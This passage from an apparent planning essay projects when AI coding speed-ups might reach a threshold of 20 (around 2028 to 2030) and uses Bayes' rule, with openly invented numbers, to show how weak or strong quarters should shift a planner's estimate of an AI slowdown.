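The coding measure comes from the August update by Lifland and colleagues. A speed-up of 1 means that AI doesn't help, so they subtract 1 and track how fast the remainder doubles. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at leading companies twice as fast, and that the remainder doubled every five months. He also estimated that at a speed-up of 20, a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. For the remainder to grow from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. If each doubling took ten months, the date would move to early 2030. If doublings still took five months but the speed-up in August had been only 1.2, it would move to about May 2029. The estimates rely heavily on staff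 surveys, so a planner should give more weight to randomised trials where they exist.

One weak quarter is rarely enough to change a plan. Suppose most of these measures look weak in 80% of quarters during a real slowdown, and in 30% of quarters otherwise (invented numbers again). By Bayes' rule, one weak quarter raises the probability of a slowdown from 70% to 86%, which is still below the water company's 90% threshold. A second raises it to 94%, and the water company could then stop preparing. One strong quarter lowers the probability from 70% to 40%, and a second lowers it to 16%, when the power company should build. These figures assume that the quarters are independent. In practice, one delayed model can make two quarters in a row look weak, so a cautious planner would wait for a third weak quarter, or for weakness in a different measure.
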